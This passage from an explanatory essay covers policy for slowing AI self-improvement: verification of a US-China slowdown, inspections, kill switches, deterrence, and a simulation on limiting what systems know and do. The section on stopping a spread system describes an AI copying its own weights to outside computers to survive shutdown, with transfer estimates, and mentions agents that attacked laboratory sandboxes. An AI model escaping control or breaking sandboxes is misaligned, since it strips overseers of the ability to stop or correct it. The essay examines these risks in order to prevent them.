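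Countries would also have to trust that others were keeping to the same limits. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than a single year. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips were, whether they were running and what kind of work they were doing. They could count chips and measure electricity use without learning many secrets, but they might need to see the software to tell research from ordinary use.

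Anthropic's dealings with METR show how difficult that could be even with a cooperative company. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the heavy redactions in METR's report, saying that publishing what drove the acceleration would have risked showing others how to go faster. A country that opened its laboratories to a rival's inspectors would run the same risk. Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology that lets parties who distrust each other verify an agreement, and the September paper calls for having such tools ready in advance.

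Inspections would have to be frequent as well as thorough. A country that cheated for 90 days before anyone noticed could increase its AI's capability about 1.7-fold if each generation took four months, but 86-fold if each took two weeks. Inspections that were frequent enough when countries signed a treaty could become too infrequent as AI development sped up.

### Stopping a system that has already spread

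All these measures work only if people know where the AI is running and can reach the machines. A system that had copied its own weights to other people's computers could keep running after its developer switched off every machine under the developer's control.

Copying an AI to another computer might not take long. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in a little over two hours. But a model that size needs several advanced AI chips to run at a useful speed, so responders could start with data centres that have such chips instead of searching every phone and laptop. A smaller version might run on ordinary computers, though it would probably be less capable.

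Finding most copies of an AI system wouldn't be enough to stop it, because any that remained might spread again. If a system had 1,000 copies and responders had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would probably miss about ten. Cutting network connections could slow the spread, and switching off whole data centres could stop copies that nobody had located. But those data centres also serve hospitals, banks and emergency services, so officials might hesitate until they were sure, and the delay would give the system more time to spread.

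People could use other AI systems to find the copies. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. The agents that attacked OpenAI's sandboxes in September found flaws that people had missed, which suggests they would be useful for this. Defending models would also need wide access to other people's computers, and an unsafe one could use that access to do a lot of damage.

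After the recent incidents, American lawmakers called for measures including an AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Lieu's office describes on its website. A law can require companies to install and maintain a kill switch, but it can't make the switch work on stolen copies in another country, so preventing theft matters more for those. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. The isolated networks proposed in the September paper would also help, if the isolation held better than the sandboxes did.

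A foreign government might try to stop a project before it reached that stage. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that sought it. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by the blogger Zvi, explains why a country that expected a rival to gain superintelligence might consider preventive action, even war. An attack on a data centre could stop a system that ran only there. But a state that misjudged its rival's progress might attack a project that was nowhere near the danger level. The September paper calls for governments to clarify how deterrence would work, to avoid unexpected escalation.

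### Who wants to slow down

By late 2026, many of the people building AI said they wanted the ability to slow it down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan discuss an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies. The letter called on the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signers committed to developing a way to slow down, which is a much smaller step than slowing down now.

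According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, The Indian Express reports, but President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it can't by itself keep a company from continuing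 development while others pause.

The United States and China had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents a few days earlier, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help each country learn sooner about an accident in the other. To agree to halt AI development, both governments would have to negotiate limits and find a way to verify them.

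Some critics doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun notes that developers have used AI models to help build their successors for years, and that attempts to have AI train better AI had brought only minor improvements. If they are right, people may have much longer to react than in the two-week example. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. His estimate is a reason not to impose an expensive halt now, but it gives people little reason to avoid preparing for one.

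Others worry that a slowdown would give a rival the lead. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a law added two to three months to each American generation, and Chinese developers otherwise progressed at the same speed without waiting, the lead would disappear after two to six generations. This is a strong argument against an indefinite American waiting period without an agreement with China, but a weaker one against a short waiting period, because a leading country has some time to spend on safety. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead partly for that reason, and also to give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

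### Limiting what a system knows and can do

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that the harm a system can do depends more on its knowledge and powers than on its intelligence. An extremely intelligent system that can't act or communicate has almost no effect on the world, while a foolish one with authority over a power grid could cause a disaster. Luuk therefore recommends restricting which actions a system can take and keeping dangerous knowledge from it.

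He supports this with a simulation in which an agent tests one hypothesis after another. The agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a share s of the hypotheses is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)s

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 has a 91% chance of picking a useful one and an agent with β = 0.1 has a 19% chance, so the more intelligent agent finds useful hypotheses 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of 9, the ratio of the two β values.

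Slow experiments limit both agents. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the fast version. Mandatory approvals also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the fast version, adding ten steps that required authorisation cut the β = 0.9 agent's advantage over the β = 0.1 agent from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

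The simulation can't show that intelligence matters little in general, because it defines intelligence as choosing well from existing hypotheses. β is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no agent in the model can be much more intelligent than one with β = 0.9. A real system might think of hypotheses that nobody had considered, or find a test that takes an hour instead of a year.

Luuk also accepts that his argument is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are fast. Much AI research is digital. He suggests slowing such processes by adding steps that depend on the physical world. Amodei's waiting period would work much like the approvals in the simulation, by adding a delay that a more intelligent system can't shorten by thinking faster. Luuk's results therefore give some support to a speed limit on self-improvement, though he argues against prioritizing limits on intelligence.

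Restricting what agents can do would have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins, regardless of the pace of research. It is harder to restrict what agents know when their job is to improve AI. A laboratory can exclude virus-making instructions from a model's training data, but a model can't do much AI research without knowing how the laboratory builds its models.
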